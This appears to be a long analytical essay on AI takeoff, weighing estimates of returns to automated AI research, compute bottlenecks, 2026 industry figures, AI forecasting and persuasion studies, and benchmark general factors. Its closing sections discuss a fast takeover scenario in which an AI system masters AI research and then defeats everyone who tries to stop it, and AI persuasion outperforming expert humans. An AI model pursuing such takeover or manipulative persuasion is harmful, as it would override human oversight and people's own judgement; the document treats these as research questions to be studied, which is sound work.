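The range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best of these estimates doesn't settle whether r is above 1. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, since the average newcomer to a booming field may be better or worse than the people already in it. Eth and Davidson also tried a rougher method. Algorithms for large problems have improved by a median of about 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States has grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of that figure. After allowing for gains in capability that efficiency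 figures miss, they put r for AI software at 1 to 4. They then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover but would stay fixed in the case they were studying. They gave a 30 to 60% chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if people did nothing to prevent it.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reached a median of 1.2 by adjusting the image recognition figure in steps:

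- They started from 1.4.
- They doubled it to 2.8, because developers can use a more efficient training method to train a more capable system as well as a cheaper one.
- They raised it to about 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning.
- They cut it to 3, because researchers with fixed hardware could no longer run more experiments each year.
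- They cut it to 1.7, because each new scale of hardware had offered researchers easy gains that fixed hardware would not. OpenAI had measured image recognition at a fixed level of ability and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, against Epoch's 9.
- They subtracted 0.5, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

The result depends heavily on the second of these steps. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, the border between the weak and strong versions, and 2.5 gives about 1.5, the value in the explosive column of the table above. Their own range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, reflects this uncertainty.

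They ran simulations over that range, also varying the initial speedup in software progress when AI took over all the research and how far software could improve before it hit a limit. They put the initial speedup at 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. In about 60% of the simulations, AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20% it made ten years' worth. They described the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The takeoffs it produces are much slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes or days, and they thought that even thirty years of progress in a year would need a radically new kind of AI.

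### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known case against accelerating growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that ideas become harder to find, that research can speed up only as much as its slowest essential step allows, and that physical and economic limits constrain sustained growth. He also pointed out that exponential gains in hardware have often produced only linear gains in performance, and he thought the claim of a sustained intelligence explosion was strong enough to need far better evidence than its defenders had offered.

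Chip research is a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over roughly the same forty years, which gives an r of nearly 5. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, but warn that both may be too high, partly because factories also improved through practice and scale. The objection that ideas become harder to find works against arguments that ignore diminishing returns, but the research model includes them.

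Thorstad's point about linear performance depends on the scale used, as with chess. His point about limits is harder to answer. Growth with r above 1 can be short or long, and nobody knows how far software is from its ceiling. By a common estimate, a person's brain does about 10^24 basic operations of learning by adulthood. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would need about 10^28, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a ten-thousandfold gain. They guessed that better data and learning methods would add more, and put the total at 6 to 16 factors of ten, though they admitted that much of this was guesswork. A defender of the strong version can also reply that a modest spurt would be enough to worry about, and Thorstad's objections count mainly against very long periods of growth.

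### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so a limit on experiments could slow progress no matter how many capable AIs are doing the research. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, AI that makes all the thinking instantaneous would halve the project's length. Even better thinking would shorten it further only by reducing the number or size of the experiments. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, and substitutes when it can.

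Davidson and Houlden assumed a middle case, in which thinking and computing power each account for half of research input. Replacing each human researcher with 30 equally good AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, would then multiply the thinking by 900 but speed up software progress only about 15 times. They also cite interviews for the AI 2027 forecast in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. The half-and-half assumption implies a slowdown of almost 70%. The researchers' guesses therefore suggest that computing power is a weaker bottleneck than Davidson and Houlden assumed, though none of the researchers had worked under such a shortage.

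Companies' spending suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that AI researchers could manage with less computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run, stop a run as soon as its result was clear, and extrapolate from small runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

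In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see whether the companies replaced one input with the other as relative prices changed. In their basic model, labour and computing power were substitutes. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to learn about the largest systems, they were complements. Whether limited computing power would prevent accelerating progress depends on which model is right, and four companies over ten years don't provide enough data to tell. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

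Two later results favour the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the main training phase improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale. Many improvements may therefore help only on bigger machines, and a stock of good algorithms would be of little use until those machines arrived. But developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to have them, and a developer with fixed hardware could look for a different kind. The other result is from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of about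 $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve came from a single run on one small problem, and newer agents may do better.

The time it takes to train new systems could also slow progress. Eth and Davidson calculated that if the first training run after full automation takes two months, and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, then all the runs together fit into 20 months, however many there are. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight. But shortening the runs uses up some of the gains in efficiency, so progress can accelerate this way only if r is high enough to make up for that. Davidson has estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and far superhuman AI one to three times as long.

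### Measurements from 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then used agents that could write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *When AI builds itself*, report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose from close to nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Willison (2026) guessed that the steep rise from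 late July came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures mostly measure AI use. An engineer can merge eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as much progress, since the extra lines may be less valuable or progress may still have to wait for the same experiments. Evidence on research judgement is more relevant. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, and in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models from 2025. The comparison covers single decisions, while a long project includes many that depend on one another.

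Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to build a test for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs. They measured ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In recent years research effort, including staff and experimental computing, has about tripled each year, and so has the efficiency of AI algorithms. Judging by how scores have risen with computing power, tripled efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. If AI is to supply the next tripling of research effort by itself, those 7 points must triple it, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

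They then estimated how much each point has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the 15% the test requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and staff productivity is only one part of research effort, so the true return per point was probably lower. They also think the return per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

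The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the main training phase alone. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements. If a tripling of effort produces a tenfold gain, the index rises by about 15 points, and each point needs to add only about 7% to keep the process going, less than the 9% they calculated. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold rises.

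So the calculation does not show that acceleration is far off, and its authors don't claim that it does. In a METR (2026) note, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They listed possible bottlenecks in data, computing and experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The companies have better figures, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much faster their algorithms are becoming.

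Even if the strong version holds for algorithms, the acceleration might stay narrow. AI could become very fast at tasks whose results are quick and easy to check, such as making a program run faster, without improving as quickly at choosing research directions or at ordinary work outside the company. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration the more likely kind in the near term. Acceleration could also stall if the easy part of an algorithm improved a great deal while another essential part stayed the same. If two processes each take half of a training run's computing, reducing one's share to zero only doubles the run's efficiency.

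### Rapid progress without the feedback loop

A company with a better AI system can also earn more or attract more investment, then buy more chips and train an even better system. This loop can sustain acceleration when r is below 1, but it depends on factories, power stations and investors, so Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower. It can also meet political resistance. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

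Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that technology could advance extremely fast on present trends alone, because of how research effort is growing across all fields. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running them falls about tenfold and the hardware for running them grows about 2.5-fold. AI research effort is still small, so its growth has little effect on the total. Once it equals human effort, its growth will largely determine how fast the total grows.

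Suppose that people and AI each contribute 100 units of research effort in some year. A year later people contribute about 104 and AI 2,500, so the total has risen 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could happen within ten years. They think a 25-fold yearly increase in AI research effort is a low estimate, because developers could use their gains to build smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, and because improvements made after the main training run would add to the growth.

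This argument does not require r to be above 1, because developers and their investors drive the trends and AI only has to become good enough at research to substitute for people. It assumes that the trends continue until then and for a while after, which is the condition in the weak version. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they meet limits on power and other inputs, and that algorithms could become another 1,000 times as efficient. Spread over a decade, that is about fivefold a year, slower than the tenfold or more of recent years but still far above 5%. The step from research effort to technology is their least certain assumption. They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive.

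MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would think no faster, and courts and parliaments would keep their usual schedules. Governments could therefore make disastrous mistakes even if no AI system had improved itself explosively or pulled ahead of its rivals.

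## How much ability beyond the human level adds

If AI becomes far more able than any person, whether through high reinvestment returns or ever larger investment, how much the extra ability achieves will depend on task returns, which differ between tasks. Beyond the human level, task returns depend partly on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because even a superintelligent player could only draw against a careful ten-year-old. A task with plenty of headroom can still give low returns if progress depends on something other than ability.

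### Chess and weighted coins

Chess leaves a lot of room for play above the human level. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that the best human players can no longer compete with software on an ordinary laptop. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess engine could still beat an engine working alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, presumably because the human would now contribute nothing. Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, nothing depends on luck, and a program can practise against itself millions of times.

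In other tasks, chance sets a ceiling that people reach quickly. If a weighted coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, and anyone who notices the weighting will be right 70% of the time. Chance also limits forecasters who give probabilities. Researchers often grade them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always gives heads a 70% chance averages 0.21, one who says 60% averages 0.22, and one who says 50% averages 0.25. The 0.21 is irreducible error, which no amount of intelligence can remove. The forecaster who says 60% has therefore made three quarters of the possible improvement over one who says 50%.

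Prediction error is irreducible only relative to the information the predictor has. A camera that tracked a coin's spin through the air, for example, might allow much better guesses about how it will land. Disagreements about whether humans are near the ceiling at some task are partly about whether a more able system could get better information, or get more out of the information everyone has.

The belief that more ability brings better results has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, AI matches skilled people and does the work faster and more cheaply. In the strong version, ability far beyond that of the best humans keeps improving results in open-ended tasks, such as running a company or winning a war. Superhuman ability has improved results in chess, as engines have demonstrated, but chess is not open-ended.

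### Long plans in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman think that ability beyond the human level adds little to long-term strategy. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will one day far outperform people in many fields. But they distinguish tasks whose results people can judge on their own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software, from goals such as maximising a company's value over a decade. A strategist with a ten-year goal has to predict the effects of each decision, which depend on other people who are hard to predict. The further ahead the strategist looks, the more uncertain those effects become, until even a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.

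Barak and Edelman cite advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified a small group of unusually accurate "superforecasters". Tetlock tells forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would have a large advantage over a human engineer, and an AI chief executive would have a much smaller one over a human chief executive.

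The mathematics of chaos gives a more exact form of the argument. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting estimate grows exponentially:

error after time t = ε × e^(λt)

- ε (epsilon) is the error in the forecaster's estimate of how things stand at the start.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which errors grow. It is a property of the system, whoever is forecasting, and has no connection with the λ in the model of research.
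- t is the time since the estimate.
- Δ (delta) is the largest error at which the forecast is still useful.
- T is the time at which the error reaches Δ, and so the limit on foresight.

At the limit, ε × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing both sides by ε and taking logarithms gives λT = ln(Δ/ε), and therefore:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

If errors double every month, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month. A forecaster whose starting error is a tenth of the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful can predict about 3.3 months ahead. Making the starting estimate a thousand times as accurate extends this to about 13.3 months, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten months.

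Ten extra months would be an advantage over a rival who can see three months ahead, but would not be enough to plan decades of history. Even ten months would be optimistic for some systems, such as the weather. Small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in weather data extends the forecast by less than the last. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

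Applying the formula to politics or business takes more guesswork. Nobody has measured λ for elections or wars, and Barak and Edelman say they use "chaotic" loosely. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the system works and is wrong only about its starting point. People often misjudge politics because they misunderstand how it works, and a more able forecaster could correct such mistakes.

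Some long projects aren't chaotic. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists also follow long-term plans, citing Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A theorem stays the same while mathematicians work on it. The chaos argument therefore applies to long plans that depend on predicting many other people, and is no reason to expect low returns to greater ability in mathematics.

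### Acting, observing and correcting

The limit T applies to someone who makes one estimate and then stops looking. An agent that keeps watching can update its estimate before the error has grown large. If errors double every month and the agent checks once a week, the error grows by less than a fifth between checks. The agent needs to notice each deviation while it is still small enough to correct, which doesn't require knowing where things will be in a year. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can keep it upright for minutes with small movements of the hand, even though they cannot predict which way it will lean in ten seconds.

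Chess engines work in much the same way, searching a limited number of moves ahead and searching again after every reply. An engine cannot tell at move 5 what the board will look like at move 40, but it wins by repeatedly choosing slightly better moves than its opponent. Small advantages can add up outside chess too. A competitor who wins 55% of contests will win the majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time. So even if each decision leaves little room for improvement, greater ability can add a lot when there are many decisions and their results accumulate.

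Barak and Edelman aim their argument at strategies that make no measurable progress along the way and benefit only those who follow them to the end. The argument is strong against such strategies. Another reader replied that an AI would need to find only one brilliant strategy that worked. But the AI would have to pick it in advance from the many that merely looked good, and chaos limits the foresight needed to do that.

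An agent can correct its plans only if it sees results soon, can act on them, and survives its mistakes. A company can try a hundred advertisements and keep the best, but people planning a coup cannot try it a hundred times. The chaos argument therefore counts more against a secret, sudden strike than against gradually accumulating money or influence. People also correct their plans as they go, so an AI's advantage would have to come from checking more often, reacting faster or handling more decisions at once.

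### Inputs that thinking cannot replace

Ability can also be limited by a shortage of something else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about how much good powerful AI could do. He started from the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input while the others stay the same. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and he listed what might be in short supply:

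- Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed however clever the biologist is.
- Data can be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Physical laws limit how fast things can move and how much computing a chip can do.
- Human institutions, such as clinical trials, laws and habits, change slowly.

Amodei added that some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can. He also thought that more capable AI would gradually find ways around some of the shortages, for example by devising experiments that biologists can run in a dish instead of in an animal. The physical laws are the only absolute limits. He estimated that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, so someone can accept all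 these limits and still expect progress about ten times as fast. Because of the limits, he expected AI that improves AI to have a smaller effect on the rest of science than people might imagine.

Software is a good place to look for such shortages, since AI already writes much of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. If AI sped up only the coding stage of making a release, these figures would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This calculation is rough, because 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been worth little. AI may also learn to do more of the testing, reviewing and planning. The gap in downloads could be harder to close, since people have limited time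 to use new programs.

The study mainly bears on the weak version of the belief. It found that even when coding became faster and cheaper, the number of finished products didn't increase to match. It leaves open how much better software would be if its designers were far more able than any person.

The AI Futures Project disputes how firm one of these limits is. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could collect experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. A system that learned as efficiently would need far less experience, and nobody has shown that teenagers are the most efficient learners possible. This is a good reply about how quickly a system could learn to drive, but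 a weaker one about how quickly it could be shown to be safe, because regulators and insurers may want millions of kilometres of safe driving before they trust a new kind of driver.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the important limits lie outside AI systems and that an AI therefore could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he expects AI's large effects to take decades because so many other things have to go right.

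### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that there are few real-world thinking tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They thought that in many other areas irreducible error is high and people are already close to that limit. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

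The AI Futures Project agreed that some forecasting error is irreducible but saw no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argued that someone asked to name the best possible forecasters would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. It also argued that evolution on the African savannah did not select people for making accurate probabilistic forecasts. It compared assuming a human ceiling to concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest person runs at that speed.

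Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had never meant that biology sets a ceiling on forecasting. They count people's tools as part of human ability, and they think irreducible error falls as polling, data and training improve. They meant that huge amounts of computation don't help in forecasting the way they do in chess, and that a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the predictive value of the available information.

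Earlier guesses about the ceiling on forecasting would have been too low, but the improvements came from people using better methods, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Neither side puts a number on the ceiling. The prediction is also hard to test if the human team's tools can include a strong AI forecaster. Then AI could outperform the team only if the people made the forecasts worse, or at least added nothing, as in chess.

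### How AI has done at forecasting

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, AI was clearly behind the best people. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions and found that they seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 was irreducible error, and the two sides disagree about this.

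The test closest to the prediction took place in early 2026 on Metaculus, a platform where people forecast public events. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team and those of leading AI systems into another, and compared the teams on 99 questions about business, politics, technology, sport and other subjects. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

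So trained people still held a narrow lead, which could have been due to chance. The test covered far more than geopolitics, and Metaculus formed its human team by combining separate forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that discussion is essential to how superforecasters work and teams consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but it bases the claim about teams on randomised trials.

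In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. Good Judgment objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also cited an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. An AI that copies market prices relies on the traders' judgement, so it could match the traders without being able to outperform them.

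On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether American states would restrict data centres. The longest ran for about four months. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

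The cup is a less direct test of the prediction than the contest between the two teams. Its human entrants competed as individuals and weren't necessarily the best in the world, and one season's winner may have been lucky. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likened such tournament successes to exhibition results.

Together, the tests strongly support the weak version. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes AI's main advantage as the speed and volume of its research, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which lets it check historical cases where a person would have to rely on judgement. Even a small advantage in accuracy can be valuable to someone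 who bets often. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, though news outlets rarely report on people who lose money this way.

The tests don't yet show whether the strong version holds for forecasting. If people already forecast nearly as well as possible, AI systems should level off near the scores of the best human teams; otherwise they should soon score clearly higher. The improvement from −20 to about −1 is large, but Metaculus found no clear trend over the four tournaments before it.

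Strategists also have to judge what would happen if they took one action instead of another, which these contests mostly don't test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions.

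### How AI has done at persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also compared AI with people chosen or trained to persuade. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers. The most successful could win up to £1,000.

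| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had studied how the AI argued and had seen what it would have said at points in their own conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared them with the AI used in the same experiment, so the two columns add up to a slightly different total in that row. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the estimates was higher than the AI's average.

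The AI's lead came mainly from how much it could write. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced about 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims closely tracked how much people changed their minds, and predicted this better than the number of accurate claims did.

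The finding contradicts the idea that skilled people already write about as persuasively as possible. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, because even a clever person struggles to talk a dog out of a bone, but a dog cannot follow an argument and the people in these experiments could. The reason for the AI's lead does not fully match either version of the belief. AI argued about as well as the best people when held to their pace and length, as the weak version holds, but its speed gave it results that none of them matched.

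In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. This is the only experiment in which people acted on what they had heard, and it comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest. But giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity is a small sacrifice for a cause that many people already support. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test persuading people to do things that harm them, which is what the prediction concerned.

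The effects also faded. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Anyone who wanted lasting influence would probably have to keep the conversations going, and people would have to be willing to keep talking.

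## Whether competence in one field carries over to others

In the fast takeover scenario, an AI system becomes extremely good at AI research and then defeats everyone who tries to stop it, which would take other skills, such as persuasion, planning and hacking. Many people who find the scenario plausible expect a system that excels at AI research to have those skills too. Much of the evidence people offer for this kind of transfer concerns other kinds of generality.

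### Three kinds of generality

A child who has had lessons in piano, French and swimming may be good at all three. In a town where richer parents pay for more lessons of every kind, the best young pianists will also tend to be the best swimmers. Neither fact shows that piano lessons improve swimming. To test that, you would have to give some children only piano lessons and then measure how well they swim.

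AI systems can be general in the same three ways:

- Breadth means that one system is good at many tasks.
- Correlation means that abilities rise together across systems, so that a system that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at law as well.
- Transfer means that competence gained in one field appears in another without training for it.

The breadth of language models is poor evidence that competence in one field carries over to others. One model can write code, translate Portuguese and explain tax law, but developers first train it to predict text from much of the public web, which contains plenty of code, Portuguese and tax law.

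The belief that competence carries over has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the AI industry as a whole comes to cover most fields because developers train systems for each one. In the strong version, a single system's competence extends to most fields it wasn't trained in. The weak version could be true even if competence never carried over between fields, and Drexler's AI services could come to cover most work this way. The fast takeover scenario needs something close to the strong version if the system that takes off was built to do AI research.

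### What a general factor is

A general factor is a single number for each test-taker that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in all their test scores. Researchers often look for it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the share of the variation that this sum captures is:

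share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

- k is the number of tests.
- r is the correlation between any two of them.

If five tests are unrelated, the correlation r between each pair is 0 and the general factor accounts for 20% of the variance in scores, which is one test's worth. If r is 0.5, the share rises to 60%. The general factor therefore summarizes the correlations and contains no information about their causes.

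In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists have argued about the cause since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the correlations he had found. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test might instead draw on a sample of many small abilities, and that tests would correlate because their samples overlapped. A more recent theory is that separate abilities strengthen one another during childhood. All three theories predict the same pattern of scores.

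AI models' scores on different tests may rise together for a simpler reason. Models differ in size, amount of training data and how much effort their developers put into training, and each of these can raise all the scores at once. Similarly, reading ability and shoe size rise together among primary school children because both increase with age.

The invented scores below come from four developers who train separately for each field. A system's score in a field depends only on its developer's effort in that field, give or take a few points, so competence in one field does not carry over to others.

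| System | Effort put into each field | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| B | 2 | 41 | 38 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 63 | 58 |
| D | 4 | 79 | 80 | 83 |

Any two columns have a correlation of about 0.99, and one factor accounts for more than 99% of the variation. But a single ability that governed all three fields could have produced the same table. The two cases give different results only when a developer changes one thing at a time. Suppose A's developer raises the effort on maths from 1 to 4 and leaves the rest alone. If nothing carries over, A will score about 80 in maths and stay near 20 in coding and law, whereas all three scores will rise if one ability governs them all.

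### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variation, with positive weights on tests as different as postgraduate science questions and computer-aided design. A much smaller second component, on the border of statistical significance, was higher for models that were good at long computer tasks and poor at vision and mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

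Other researchers have found a larger first factor. Krakauer used five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten common benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), used the separate parts of one large reasoning benchmark. *Messier* (2026) is an exception. It covers tests of AI agents and ranks the models within each benchmark before looking for a common factor.

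| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | From an index of 39 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variation the tests share) |
| *Messier* | 162 to 169 | 9 to 28 | 25 to 33.5% |

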